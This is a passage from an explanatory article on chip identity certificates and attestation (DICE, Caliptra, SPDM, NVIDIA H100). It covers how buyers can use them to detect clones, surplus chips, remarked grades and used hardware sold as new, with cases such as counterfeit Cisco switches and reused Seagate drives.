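| PUF | Only the correction note is stored | Cells drift, and an attacker may measure them in use | The die |
| Separate security chip | The secret is in the security chip | Exposed wiring | The security chip |

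A key in a separate chip provides no direct evidence about the processor next to it. In the switch units of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, the identity may be in an external security chip, in a security block inside the component, or in a TPM, depending on the part, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. A buyer therefore needs to know which chip holds the key to determine what a valid answer proves.

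### The maker's identity and the owner's

A chip can have more than one identity. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard from computer networking, defines two kinds. The maker installs the initial device identifier (IDevID) before shipping the device, and it stays the same for the device's life. The Trusted Computing Group compares it to a cryptographic version of the serial number plate. It usually contains the model name, serial number and public key, all signed by the maker. The owner can later add a local device identifier (LDevID), much as a company puts its own asset tag on a laptop.

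A chip buyer mainly needs the IDevID, because it is the identity that can be traced to the maker. In Caliptra, its certificate expires on December 31, 9999, which is convenient for equipment that may run for many years.

Neither identifier covers firmware, the software built into a device. If someone replaced a genuine chip's firmware, the new firmware might use the chip's key to sign false statements. A method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) addresses this by making most of the chip's keys depend on its firmware.

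DICE relies on a hash function, H, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it reads the device secret and computes

secret₁ = H(device secret, H(first firmware)).

The hardware then blocks access to the device secret until the next restart. The first firmware receives only secret₁, and before starting the next piece of firmware it computes

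secret₂ = H(secret₁, H(second firmware)).

Each stage derives a key pair from its secret, erases what it no longer needs and signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and firmware fingerprint. Two chips with identical firmware have different keys because their device secrets differ. If someone alters the first firmware on one chip, secret₁ changes, and so does every key derived from it. The altered firmware can't recover the old keys because it never had access to the device secret.

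Caliptra combines both ideas. Its main keys form a chain:

| Key | Ingredients | Who signs its certificate | What changes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | Device secret | The maker | Nothing |
| LDevID | Device secret and the owner's random number | The IDevID key | The owner programs a new random number |
| First firmware key | The LDevID's secret, the first firmware and the security settings | The LDevID key | New first firmware or settings |
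| Runtime firmware key | The previous secret and the main firmware | The first firmware key | New main firmware |

The chip can produce all but the first of these certificates by itself, and it does the whole calculation in under 200 milliseconds.

The owner's random number protects against theft of the device secret before delivery. Someone who copied that secret at the factory could compute the IDevID key and impersonate the chip indefinitely. But if the owner programs a random number into the chip on arrival and records the new LDevID, the thief can't compute the LDevID key. From then on, the owner should accept only the recorded LDevID. The owner must be connected to the real chip when recording it, since a thief with the device secret could try to register a false LDevID instead. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to set up this step so that a remote attacker can't get between them and the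 chip.

This protection mostly helps people who buy the chip new. The fuses that hold the random number have only a few slots, each of which can be written once, and CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to find any unused. The chip still works without a free slot, but its new owner has to rely on identities that someone else may have had a chance to copy.

Large owners may also sign their own certificates for the chips they receive. According to a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared designs for data centers, this lets a data center with equipment from ten makers check everything against one root key instead of ten. It also means that if a thief later steals a maker's signing key, the owner's certificates for chips already installed remain trustworthy. The owner still has to rely on the maker's certificate on the day the chip arrives,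 so the check at delivery is the important one.

### How the buyer checks the answer

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF, gives the buyer a common way to request certificates from all these different chips. A server, or the small controller that manages it, first agrees with the component on a protocol version and algorithms. It then requests the certificate chain and sends a challenge. It can also request an attestation, a signed report on the device's identity and firmware.

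A component can hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. On BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network processor, slot 0 holds the maker's chain, and customers can put their own chains in other slots. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes six levels of certificates in the maker's chain. The top three come with the device's firmware image. The factory writes the fourth into protected memory. The device creates the last two each time it starts, and it signs its reports with the private key that matches the sixth.

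Suppose a buyer has a new accelerator in a server and has received its chain. The check then has four parts.

**Getting the root certificate from the maker.** The device's chain may include a root certificate, but the buyer shouldn't trust that copy. A counterfeiter can easily create a root key, label it with the maker's name and sign a full set of certificates below it. Every signature in that chain would be correct. The buyer therefore downloads the root certificate from the maker and checks the chain against it, which rules out a chain that the counterfeiter invented. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the certificates for some NVIDIA products with their fingerprints, so a buyer can verify a copy from another source.

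The buyer's software then checks each signature in the chain from the device's certificate up to that root. If a counterfeiter has changed a model name or serial number in a genuine certificate, its signature will no longer match, but an exact copy of the certificate will still pass.

**Checking for revocation.** A maker may learn that a key has leaked, or that a factory signed certificates it shouldn't have. The maker can't delete the affected certificates from the chips, so it publishes a notice withdrawing them, called a revocation. The buyer's software sends a certificate's serial number to the maker's server, which returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Many makers use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for this check.

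NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample query that checks whether a certificate for the GH100, the die in its H100 accelerator, has been revoked. The certificate belongs to the branch used to verify firmware values, but the procedure is the same for device identities. The reply is "good" and stays valid for 24 hours. The sample command leaves out the random number that would tie the reply to the query, so someone who controlled the buyer's network could replay an earlier "good" for up to a day after a revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field in the company's own verifier that shows whether the random numbers match, and a careful buyer would check that it is true.

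"Good" only means that the maker hasn't withdrawn the certificate. This step won't detect a leaked key that the maker doesn't know about. The service also may not cover every certificate. CHIPS Alliance recommends that makers run such a service for the IDevID, but there is no general service for Caliptra's LDevIDs, so owners have to keep their own list of the LDevIDs they accept.

Revocation also differs from deactivation, the Open Compute Project draft's term for what happens when a firmware update changes one of the DICE keys. The old certificate stops working because the chip no longer has the matching key, but reinstalling the old firmware restores the key and the certificate works again. The draft warns owners not to rely on deactivation to get rid of a certificate permanently.

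Finally, the buyer's software sends a challenge, and the device signs it with the private key that matches the last certificate in the chain. In SPDM, the signature also covers the earlier messages, so an attacker can't alter them undetected. This step rules out replayed answers and clones that have only a copied certificate chain.

Each of the four parts is of little use alone, because a counterfeiter can pass the challenge with a newly generated key and the other three parts with a copied file. Passing all four shows that the responder can currently use a private key that the maker has certified and not revoked. It doesn't show where the responder is, or whether anyone has stolen or borrowed the key.

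### NVIDIA's H100

The H100, a data-center accelerator from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, is the first NVIDIA processor to support confidential computing, a way of running programs so that even the server's owner can't read the data. A hospital that rents an H100 to process patient records needs to know that it is sending them to a real H100 and not to software imitating one. NVIDIA built the chip's identity check for such customers, but anyone buying a used H100 can benefit from it too.

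NVIDIA has published overviews of the system but few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs much of it. On a server with eight H100s, they intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and verification software to extract the certificates and reports, then compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Parts of the chip's inner workings remain uncertain, including which of two internal processors produces the reports, but the certificates are fairly clear.

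During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the H100's fuses. The key is different in every chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor inside the GPU has access to it. The chain above and below this key has five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's driver, then a local copy replaces it | Its own |
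| Model | NVIDIA's driver | Root |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | Model |
| Device identity | The GPU | Provisioner |
| Attestation | The GPU | Device identity |

The provisioner level probably exists to limit the damage from a compromised signing machine. In NVIDIA's switch equipment, the corresponding certificates belong to individual provisioning facilities, and NVIDIA notes that each factory has several. If the H100 follows the same pattern, NVIDIA could revoke one machine's certificate without affecting chips from the others.

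The attestation key at the bottom of the chain follows the same principle as DICE. The GPU derives the key from its fused secret and fingerprints of its firmware, then signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key rather than the device identity key.

The verifier collects the five certificates and replaces the root with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's server whether any certificate has been revoked. If these checks pass, it requests a report from the GPU and checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate. The report has 64 entries with fingerprints of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version. A mismatch is worth investigating, but it points to altered firmware or settings and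 doesn't by itself mean the chip is counterfeit.

The device identity certificate matters most to a buyer worried about counterfeits, because in it NVIDIA asserts that a public key belongs to a specific, authentic NVIDIA GPU. The certificates above it connect that GPU to a model. NVIDIA describes the whole check more broadly, as cryptographic proof that "GPU hardware is genuine" and runs authentic firmware.

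That wording is reasonable if "GPU hardware" means the die. But an H100 as sold also includes memory stacks, a package, a circuit board and a cooler, none of which contain the key. The certificate dates from manufacturing, so it can't record anything later, such as wear, a repair or a change of owner. A maker could include more in a certificate, such as a speed grade or a production date, which would help against some kinds of false label.

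The timing of provisioning limits what a maker can include in a chip's certificate. If the maker signs it before packaging, it can't describe the package. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions argues that every hand-off, from wafer to die to package to board, should produce its own certificate that refers to the previous one. That would give a buyer much more to check, but every company along the way would have to run a trustworthy signing system.

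### What the buyer needs to run the check

The cryptography takes very little computing power, but the H100 check needs a fairly specific server because it is part of confidential computing, which also depends on the server's main processor. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), that must be an Intel processor with a feature called TDX or an AMD processor with one called SEV. The buyer has to create a protected virtual machine on that server, give it control of the GPU and switch the GPU into confidential mode. The verifier also needs a connection to NVIDIA's revocation and firmware services.

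The software versions must also be compatible. One set of NVIDIA release notes lists minimum versions for the GPU's firmware, the server's operating system kernel, the virtual machine's operating system and the verifier. A used H100 with old firmware may need an update before the check will run. With this many parts to configure, a first failure is probably more often due to a setup problem than a counterfeit, so a buyer should try a known genuine GPU in the same server before accusing the seller.

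This is a small job for a cloud company that already runs such servers, but a broker or repair shop with an ordinary test computer would have to buy new equipment to do it. It also wouldn't have helped with the fake RTX 4090s, because that card doesn't support confidential computing and a dead card couldn't have answered a challenge anyway.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, hasn't made this much easier. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one GPU as identical to Hopper's, and the requirements for the main processor are the same. Outside services can do part of the work, such as one from Intel that verifies both the H100 and Blackwell's B200. This gives the buyer a second company's assessment, but the buyer still needs a suitable server.

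The parts around the GPU have become easier to check. According to NVIDIA, some of its newer equipment has external security chips whose certificates an administrator can read through Redfish, a common standard for managing servers remotely. BlueField-3 and the newer ConnectX-9 network chip return their certificate chains over SPDM. An administrator could query hundreds of these parts from a desk, without creating a virtual machine on each server. However, a key in an external security chip identifies only that chip, and the GPU beside it could have been replaced since leaving the factory.

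The H100 has a fused key, a certificate and a built-in SPDM responder, so requiring a confidential computing server looks more like a product decision than a hardware limit. If NVIDIA offered a simple identity query that worked in any server, far more buyers of used H100s could run it.

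## Clones, surplus chips and false labels

Inspection is poor at detecting good clones, overproduced chips and false speed grades. A device certificate can expose all of these, but only if the maker issues it properly and the buyer checks it properly. For example, a maker that signs certificates before testing is finished will certify some chips that later fail. A buyer who never compares the certificate with the label will accept a remarked chip, because its certificate is valid.

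### What a cloner can't copy

Copying a circuit exactly doesn't copy the device key, because the key isn't part of the layout. If the original chip keeps its secret in fuses, the copy's fuses are blank. If the original uses a PUF, the same circuit in different silicon produces a different secret. The cloner can program a new key into the copy, but the maker has never signed a certificate for that key.

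Copying a genuine chip's memory doesn't help either, at least if the design is careful. PolarFire is a family of FPGAs (user-configurable chips) from the American chipmaker Microchip. According to Microchip's *Supply Chain Assurance Certificate*, each chip stores its private key in an encrypted form that depends on its own PUF. A cloner who copied the encrypted key to another chip couldn't use it there.

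The keys also have to differ from chip to chip. In New Electronics' *Built in crypto functions help to combat the prevalence of counterfeit components*, G. Richard Newell of Microsemi, an FPGA maker that now belongs to Microchip, warns against giving a whole product line the same mark. Once counterfeiters learn how to reproduce a shared mark, they can put it in every fake. If each chip has its own private key, counterfeiters who extract one can imitate only that chip, and the maker can revoke its certificate once it finds out.

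A PolarFire chip can check its own certificate. When a computer requests the certificate, the chip compares it with its serial number and key, then returns a result code. Microchip's *PolarFire FPGA and PolarFire SoC FPGA System Services User Guide* (2026) lists four results: the certificate is valid, it doesn't match the device, its signature is wrong, or the PUF or storage has failed. The check helps diagnose faults but is no use against clones, because whoever builds a clone can make it always report a valid certificate.

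For that, the buyer's computer has to send a challenge and verify the chip's signature itself. Microchip offers the signing function only on the "S" versions of the chip. With other versions, a buyer could get similar evidence by encrypting a design so that only the chip with the certified key can load it. If the chip then runs the design, it must have had the private key. Microchip's *SPPS Protocols* describes a programming system that can use PolarFire's factory keys in this way.

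### The counterfeit Cisco switches

In the fall of 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on its network switches, and some of them stopped working. They appeared to be Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches. While negotiating replacements with the vendor, the company learned that they were suspected counterfeits. The security firm F-Secure then examined them, mainly to find out whether they contained a backdoor into the company's network.

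In *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020), F-Secure compared two of the counterfeits with a genuine switch from an authorized distributor. One counterfeit still had its old software. The other had received the upgrade and no longer worked as a switch, although it still displayed messages on a console, including a warning that it "may not have been manufactured by Cisco or with Cisco's authorization". The startup log showed that the software had passed its signature checks but the hardware had failed a later test. Going back to the old software didn't fix the switch.

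The external differences were small. The port numbers were bright white instead of gray, the lettering was misaligned, the mode button had a slightly different shape, and a small square next to the management port was greenish instead of bright yellow. These differences are easy to see next to a genuine switch, but few buyers have one on hand or would think to compare such details.

Inside, neither counterfeit had Cisco's holographic sticker. One had traces of soldering around a memory chip and an extra component on the underside of a board. On the other, someone had used a laser to remove the markings from two chips. Some other differences were weak evidence of counterfeiting, because both counterfeits were labeled as an earlier version of the switch than the genuine one, and makers change parts between versions. The board with the erased markings was so close to Cisco's that Janushkevich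 suspects the counterfeiters had Cisco's design files or spent heavily on reconstructing them.

Cisco's switch software tests whether the hardware is authentic, but the counterfeiters had defeated that test in both units. The owner saw ordinary working switches until the upgrade, when they failed the test and the warning appeared.

The test may have been sound, but it ran inside the switch, where the counterfeiters controlled the hardware and anything the owner might see of the result. If the owner's computer had sent a challenge and verified the signature with Cisco's public key, the counterfeiters would have needed a correct signature, and silencing a warning inside the switch wouldn't have helped. The upgraded counterfeit failed Cisco's test, so it would probably have failed an outside one too.

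F-Secure found no backdoor. In Channel Futures' *Counterfeit Cisco Switches Investigation Finds Security Posture Weakened*, Janushkevich suggests that the counterfeiters were probably just trying to make money. The case shows that an owner can go a long time without noticing that a built-in check isn't working, but two switches from a single buyer can't show how common such fakes are.

A buyer of accelerators could make a similar mistake. NVIDIA's verifier runs on the server, not in the GPU, which is fine if the buyer already owns the server. But someone who buys a complete used server and runs the check on it is trusting a machine the seller set up. It is safer to pick the random number on another computer, have the GPU sign a report that includes it, and verify the report there. NVIDIA's remote service can also verify the report.

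### Rejects and overproduced chips

An overproduced chip contains a genuine circuit, so whether it passes a check depends on whether it also has a certificate. Microsemi's *Overview of Supply Chain Assurance of Intelligent ICs* (2013) describes a factory process meant to keep certificates out of surplus chips. The process relies on a hardware security module, a hardened computer that holds the signing key at the test site and erases the key if someone tampers with the module.

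When a wafer arrives for testing, the module checks features that the designers built into the circuit to confirm that it is the expected wafer. It then creates and loads a secret key for each device. After the plant has packaged, tested and graded the chips, only those that pass receive a certificate. The module logs every certificate, so Microsemi knows how many exist. According to Microchip's *Secure Hardware*, the company uses such modules at both stages for its FPGAs.

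If the maker signs a chip's certificate before the final test, a chip that fails may still carry a valid certificate and will pass a buyer's check until the maker revokes that certificate. Signing after the test avoids this, because a reject then leaves the plant with a key but no certificate. The procedure Chowdhury and colleagues describe seems open to this problem, since the certificate authority signs before final testing and the test house writes the certificates into the chips during it. A maker that works this way needs a list of the failed chips and has to trust whoever compiled it.

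| Surplus chip | If the maker signs before the final test | If the maker signs after the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Certificate may be valid until revoked | No certificate |
| Good chip that the test house certifies but hides | Certificate is valid until revoked | Certificate is valid until revoked |
| Chip that never went through provisioning | No certificate | No certificate |

Good chips that a test house hides from the maker are the hardest to deal with because they pass every test, so the maker has to compare counts. Suppose 9,300 chips pass, but the test house reports and delivers only 9,000. If the other 300 have certificates, the security module's log contains 9,300 entries, and the maker revokes the certificates of the 300 whose serial numbers don't match a delivered chip. If the test house kept those 300 away from the module to avoid the count, they have no certificates.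 A buyer who runs the full check on one of the 300 will therefore find that its certificate is either revoked or missing.

This only works if the test house can't alter the log and the maker compares it with the deliveries. A maker that lets the test house run its own signing system and accepts a monthly total from it is trusting the company it wants to check. The module also doesn't test chips, so if the plant's test machine passes a faulty one, the module will presumably sign a certificate for it. Microsemi wrote the overview to promote its products and gives no figures on how many surplus chips the process has caught.

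Some problems appear only after the maker has signed a chip's certificate. Microsemi lists theft, production failures and failed retests of stored chips among the reasons to revoke a certificate. Stolen finished chips come with valid certificates, so a buyer depends on the maker noticing the theft and knowing which serial numbers were taken.

Some failed chips reach customers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test equipment maker Teradyne recalls that customers returned some devices to a previous employer of hers. After a lengthy investigation, the employer found that the devices had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain and that somebody had then picked them up and distributed them. Basoco doesn't identify the chip or explain how the rejects got out.

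If that employer had signed certificates after the final test, its customers could have spotted the rejects on arrival, provided they knew that every good chip of that model has a certificate. The employer's engineers could also have read the serial numbers of the returned chips and looked up their test results, which might have replaced much of the investigation.

Even a check inside the chip is useful against rejects, because the silicon is genuine and its behavior is unaltered. Microchip lists a missing or invalid certificate among the errors that can occur when someone loads a design into a PolarFire chip. A customer who had never thought about counterfeits might therefore discover the problem, although the chip may already be on a board by then.

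### Chips that stay locked

A certificate exposes a surplus chip only if somebody checks it. Hardware metering doesn't depend on the buyer checking anything, because a metered chip stays locked until its designer activates it. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) describes the main techniques.

Logic locking is the basic defense against surplus chips. In a common form, the designer adds extra gates to the circuit, each with one input connected to a key bit. Each gate passes its signal on unchanged if the bit is right and inverts it if the bit is wrong. With a hundred or more such gates, the circuit produces nonsense unless the key is correct. Only the designer has the key, so any extra chips the foundry makes won't work without the designer's help.

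If every chip used the same key, one leak would unlock them all. Active metering avoids this by combining the lock with a PUF, so that each chip needs its own activation code. In a toy version, suppose the circuit needs the key 1011 and one chip's PUF produces 0110. The designer compares the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

1011 compared with 0110 gives 1101.

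The designer sends 1101 to the chip as its activation code. The chip compares the code with its PUF value in the same way and recovers the key:

1101 compared with 0110 gives 1011.

Another chip, whose PUF produces 0011, would get 1110 from the same code and stay locked. A real design must also keep the PUF value secret, because anyone with both that value and the activation code could calculate the key.

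Locking makes testing harder because a plant can't easily tell whether a chip that produces nonsense is locked or broken. In a technique called the secure split test, the plant tests the locked chips, but the designer decides which ones pass, and the plant packages a die only after the designer approves it. This also helps keep rejects from being sold. However, the two companies have to exchange several rounds of messages, which is a lot of trouble for a cheap chip.

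FPGAs make it easier for a design's owner to limit how many working products a contract factory makes, because a blank FPGA does nothing useful until someone loads a design into it. Security World Market's *Microsemi and Thales partnership could save millions* describes a Thales security module that generates a separate authorization code for each Microsemi chip. Only that chip can decrypt the code, and a counter in the module limits how many codes the factory can get. If the limit is 1,000, the factory can still solder a genuine FPGA onto a 1,001st board, but the board won't work, whereas a log of certificates would only have revealed the extra board afterwards.

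None of this helps once a chip is active, because it then works for anyone who has it, including a thief or a scrap dealer.

### Comparing the certificate with the label

A remarked chip passes a certificate check because its key and certificate are genuine. The fraud can be detected only if someone compares the certificate with the label and the certificate records whatever the remarker changed.

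PolarFire's certificate is meant for checking a chip against its label and shipping papers. According to Microchip, the certificate combines the chip's serial number, date code, enabled features and public key under one signature. Microchip advises customers to treat any mismatch as a sign of possible fraud.

Suppose a dealer buys a PolarFire chip of the standard speed grade, assembled in 2021. The dealer sands off the label and prints a new one with a faster grade and a 2025 date. Suppose also that Microchip recorded the speed grade in the certificate. The buyer reads the certificate and compares:

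| | New label | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MPF300 | MPF300 |
| Speed grade | Fast | Standard |
| Assembly date | Week 10 of 2025 | Week 31 of 2021 |

Changing "standard" to "fast" in the certificate would invalidate its signature, and a certificate copied from a faster chip would have the wrong serial number and public key. PolarFire's self-check has a separate result code for each case. The dealer's best option is probably to leave the certificate unchanged and rely on buyers not reading it.

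An inspector would have difficulty detecting the false label on this chip, since both grades can contain the same die. The chip may run at the higher speed on a cool test bench and make errors only in a hot cabinet. An electrical test would need to run the chip at full speed across the full temperature range, whereas reading a certificate takes seconds.

But the certificate may not include the grade. Microchip's public description of the PolarFire certificate mentions "enabled features" without explaining whether these include speed. Microchip's *Device Certificate Information* lists the main fields as the signed region, the public key and the serial number. For SmartFusion2, an older Microchip family, Microsemi's *Using Device Certificate System Service in SmartFusion2* (2020) lists all the fields, including one for temperature, speed and voltage grade. The note gives a chip with a falsely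 raised speed grade as an example of what the certificate can expose.

The note also includes a sample certificate, which wouldn't expose a dealer who had printed the speed grade "-1" on a standard M2S090. The chip on the demonstration board has the part number M2S090TS-1FGG484, but the certificate's product field contains only "M2S090", and its grade field contains a generic filler value. Microsemi may have filled in the grade on other chips or simplified the sample for print. A buyer who wants to rely on the grade field should first check what it contains in the certificate of a chip known to be genuine.

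Even a field with real data can need interpretation. The date code in the sample is "6241" when read as text. Reversed, it is 1426, which would be week 26 of 2014 in the usual format. That seems the likely meaning, but a buyer who guessed wrong might accuse an honest dealer.

A grade mismatch isn't always fraud either. A maker that runs short of slow chips may fill an order with faster ones and label them as slow. The certificate would then list a better grade than the label, and the customer would lose nothing.

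Microsemi also describes a way to catch false speed grades without anyone reading labels. Engineers prepare an FPGA design for a particular speed grade. When someone tries to load a design for the faster grade into a remarked chip, the programming tool can compare the design's grade with the one in the chip's certificate and report the mismatch. This is probably more reliable than asking a warehouse worker to compare codes, but it again depends on the maker having recorded the grade in the certificate.

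### Certificates that name only the model

Accelerator certificates contain less about the product. NVIDIA lists about thirty items that its GPU check can report, and most concern certificates and firmware. The ones that identify the hardware include the model and a unique ID, but not a speed grade or date code. So the check could expose an older type of GPU with a newer model's label, but it couldn't detect a false date on a genuine GPU. To verify the date, the buyer would have to ask NVIDIA to look up the unique ID.

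The certificate check also depends on how precisely the model field describes the product. The H100 and its successor, the H200, use the same type of die and differ mainly in memory. If a certificate identifies only the die, an H100 relabeled as an H200 would pass the check, although the buyer could detect the missing memory by running ordinary diagnostic software.

In NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor, by contrast, one certificate contains a single fingerprint that covers both the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware, according to NVIDIA. A buyer can't read a product grade from the fingerprint and can only compare it with a published value for the same configuration and firmware. If the two differ, the cause could be either the hardware or the firmware.

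Many chips have a model number that software can read but no signature to protect it. To display the name of a graphics card, a computer normally reads an identification number from the card and looks up the matching name. On some cards, a counterfeiter can change the firmware so that an old model reports the number of a newer one. The speed data on memory modules has the same weakness. Checking these numbers is still worthwhile because many remarkers change only the outside of the chip. However, a matching number is weak evidence that the label is true.

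| What the buyer reads | Signed by the maker | False labels it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with model, grade and date | Yes | Model, grade and date |
| Microsemi's sample certificate | Yes | Model and date |
| NVIDIA's GPU report | Yes | Model |
| Plain model number | No | Model, if the counterfeiter changed only the label |

A record outside the chip could cover the entire label. Balla and colleagues propose a public database with a 714-byte entry for each chip. Each entry contains fingerprints of the chip's identifier and package markings, the current owner, and a flag for defective chips. If a remarker changed any part of the label, its fingerprint would no longer match, so the maker wouldn't have to predict which details a fraudster might alter. The flag could also help identify rejects. But a buyer would have to transcribe the markings exactly, and every company that handled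 the chip would have to update the entry. The system exists as open-source demonstration software, and brokers of used parts seem unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

### Fake graphics cards

A certificate check couldn't have exposed the fake RTX 4090 cards, because NVIDIA doesn't offer one for that model. Even if it did, the dead fakes wouldn't have responded.

Whether this lack of response helps the buyer depends on what the seller promised. A repair shop expects a dead card, and a genuine one wouldn't respond either, so the shop would still need its microscope. Someone who paid for a working card can reject one that doesn't respond, but a blank screen is already reason enough to return it.

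The check would be more useful against a fake that works, such as an old graphics card with altered firmware and a new label. The computer would display the false name, and light use might not reveal the difference. A certificate in the GPU would contain the real model name. Until consumer cards have one, the buyer's main protection is a speed test.

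## Used chips sold as new

If a buyer orders a new H100 and receives one that has spent three years in a data center, the chip will still pass an identity check, because its key works and its certificate doesn't change with use. Even an old production date wouldn't prove that the chip had been used, since an unsold chip can sit in a warehouse for years.

The buyer needs evidence of what happened to the chip after it left the factory. The device key doesn't provide that, but it can stop a seller from attaching one chip's records to another chip, a trick sellers of used hard drives tried in 2025.

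### The repair trade in Shenzhen

China has enough worn accelerators to support a repair industry. The United States blocked sales of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, but many arrived through the gray market. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites industry sources who said some of these GPUs had been running around the clock for years. The sources also said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

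About a dozen workshops in Shenzhen advertise such repairs, according to Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China*. One refurbishes up to 500 AI GPUs a month and tests them in a room of 256 servers. The work ranges from resoldering to replacing the memory stacks. The Decoder describes a second firm that repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original price. At those maximum rates, the two firms would return about 8,400 GPUs to service in a year.

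Selling a repaired H100 as new is fraud, but repairing it for its owner or reselling it as used deceives nobody, whatever the export rules say. A good repair makes the fraud easier, because the GPU comes back clean and tested, perhaps with a new fan. There don't seem to be any public figures on how many used accelerators are offered as new. The loss to the buyer could be large, because an H100 that has run continuously for three years may already be at the age when repairs begin.

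### The Seagate hard drives

The best-documented recent case of this fraud involves hard drives. In January 2025 a German buyer received two supposedly new 14-terabyte Seagate drives. The casings had minor damage, but the standard usage record, SMART, looked normal. A few days later the buyer read a second record, FARM, which Seagate keeps on its server drives. It showed that the drives had run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours, according to heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*. Two replacements the buyer ordered from another dealer had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that people can reset the SMART values and said that the FARM hours were probably correct.

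Hundreds of other buyers then came forward. heise online's *Hard disk fraud* reports that their drives had run for more than 25,000 hours on average, or nearly three years without a break. Some of the shops that sold the drives were on Seagate's list of official dealers.

Buyers had started using serial numbers to check warranty end dates on Seagate's website, so sellers gave old drives the serial numbers of newer ones. heise online's *Ironwolf also affected* describes drives with recent dates on their stickers and a warranty that apparently ran until 2029, although FARM still showed a few thousand hours of use. Next, sellers changed the total hours in FARM as well. According to heise online's *Even more sophisticated*, buyers then had to check less prominent entries, such as the running time of the individual read heads. Seagate explained that FARM draws on several internal logs and that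 someone with enough knowledge can clear them.

In May 2025, Seagate staff and Malaysian officials raided a storage room near Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that workers there reset the SMART values, then cleaned, relabeled and repackaged the drives. They also turned some cheap desktop drives into more expensive surveillance models. A Seagate sales manager had noticed the unusually low prices online.

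The officials also found drives from Western Digital and Toshiba. Unlike Seagate's drives, these don't store usage data that resists erasure, so the same fraud is harder to prove. This is probably part of the reason nearly all the complaints were about Seagate.

Many of the drives probably came from Chinese miners of Chia, a cryptocurrency mined using storage space. heise online estimates that about a million drives left that network once mining became unprofitable. A similar surge of used accelerators could reach the market if several large data centers replaced theirs at the same time.

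Old drives were still being sold as new in 2026. In March, the Austrian data recovery company Attingo opened several "new" external drives and found internal drives made between 2009 and 2021, according to Volný's *Pozor na levné SSD z internetu*. Attingo could still recover previous users' files. Accelerator buyers can't expect to find leftover data like this, because an accelerator's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

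### Registries and revocation

A maker could keep a registry with an entry for each device certificate. Suppose a dealer offers a new accelerator whose certificate has the serial number 1047, and the registry contains the following:

| Event | Date | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | March 2023 | Maker |
| First activated | May 2023 | First owner |
| Retired | June 2026 | First owner |

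The buyer runs the certificate check and looks up the entry for 1047. Copying a newer accelerator's serial number won't help the dealer, because the old chip would then fail the challenge. Seagate's warranty lookup lacked this protection, since it returned accurate information about whatever number the buyer typed in, whether or not that number belonged to the drive. In one case Seagate's support staff spotted the fraud, but only after the buyer contacted them and they found that a drive with that number had first gone to someone in the United States.

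A dealer has the best chance of selling used chips as new when the registry is incomplete. In the public database that Balla and colleagues propose, each chip has a production stage, from fabrication through board assembly and system integration to the end user. The software rejects any update that would move a chip back to an earlier stage, so a dealer can't relist a chip in use as stock. But the owner has to report each change. If a cloud company builds its own servers and never reports that its chips have gone into service, the database will still list them as unused three years later.

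A maker could close this gap by designing the chip to stay locked until it contacts the registry, so that every first activation has a date. The drawbacks are considerable, since an isolated data center couldn't start its own hardware without a workaround, and the maker could refuse to activate a chip for reasons unrelated to counterfeiting. A milder option is to log the first time anyone asks the maker's server whether a chip's certificate is still valid. This requires almost nothing extra, but it misses every accelerator whose owner never runs the identity check, and most owners outside confidential computing have no need to run it.

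Revoking a chip's certificate when the chip is scrapped is simpler for the next buyer than relying on a registry. Suppose a company pays a recycler to shred 1,000 accelerators and sends their serial numbers to the maker, which revokes all 1,000 certificates. If the recycler secretly sells some of them, the ordinary certificate check will show that their certificates are revoked, so the buyer doesn't need to know that a registry exists. The maker must confirm that the request came from the owner. Otherwise a disgruntled employee, or a competitor with a list of serial numbers, could get the certificates of working machines revoked.

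Revocation suits chips that the owner wants destroyed. An owner who plans to sell has an incentive not to revoke, because an H100 with a revoked certificate can't be used for confidential computing and will sell for less. A revoked certificate also doesn't show whether an accelerator is worn or stolen. For lawful resale, a registry entry such as "in use from May 2023 to June 2026" is much better, because it shows the next buyer when the chip was used and leaves the certificate valid.

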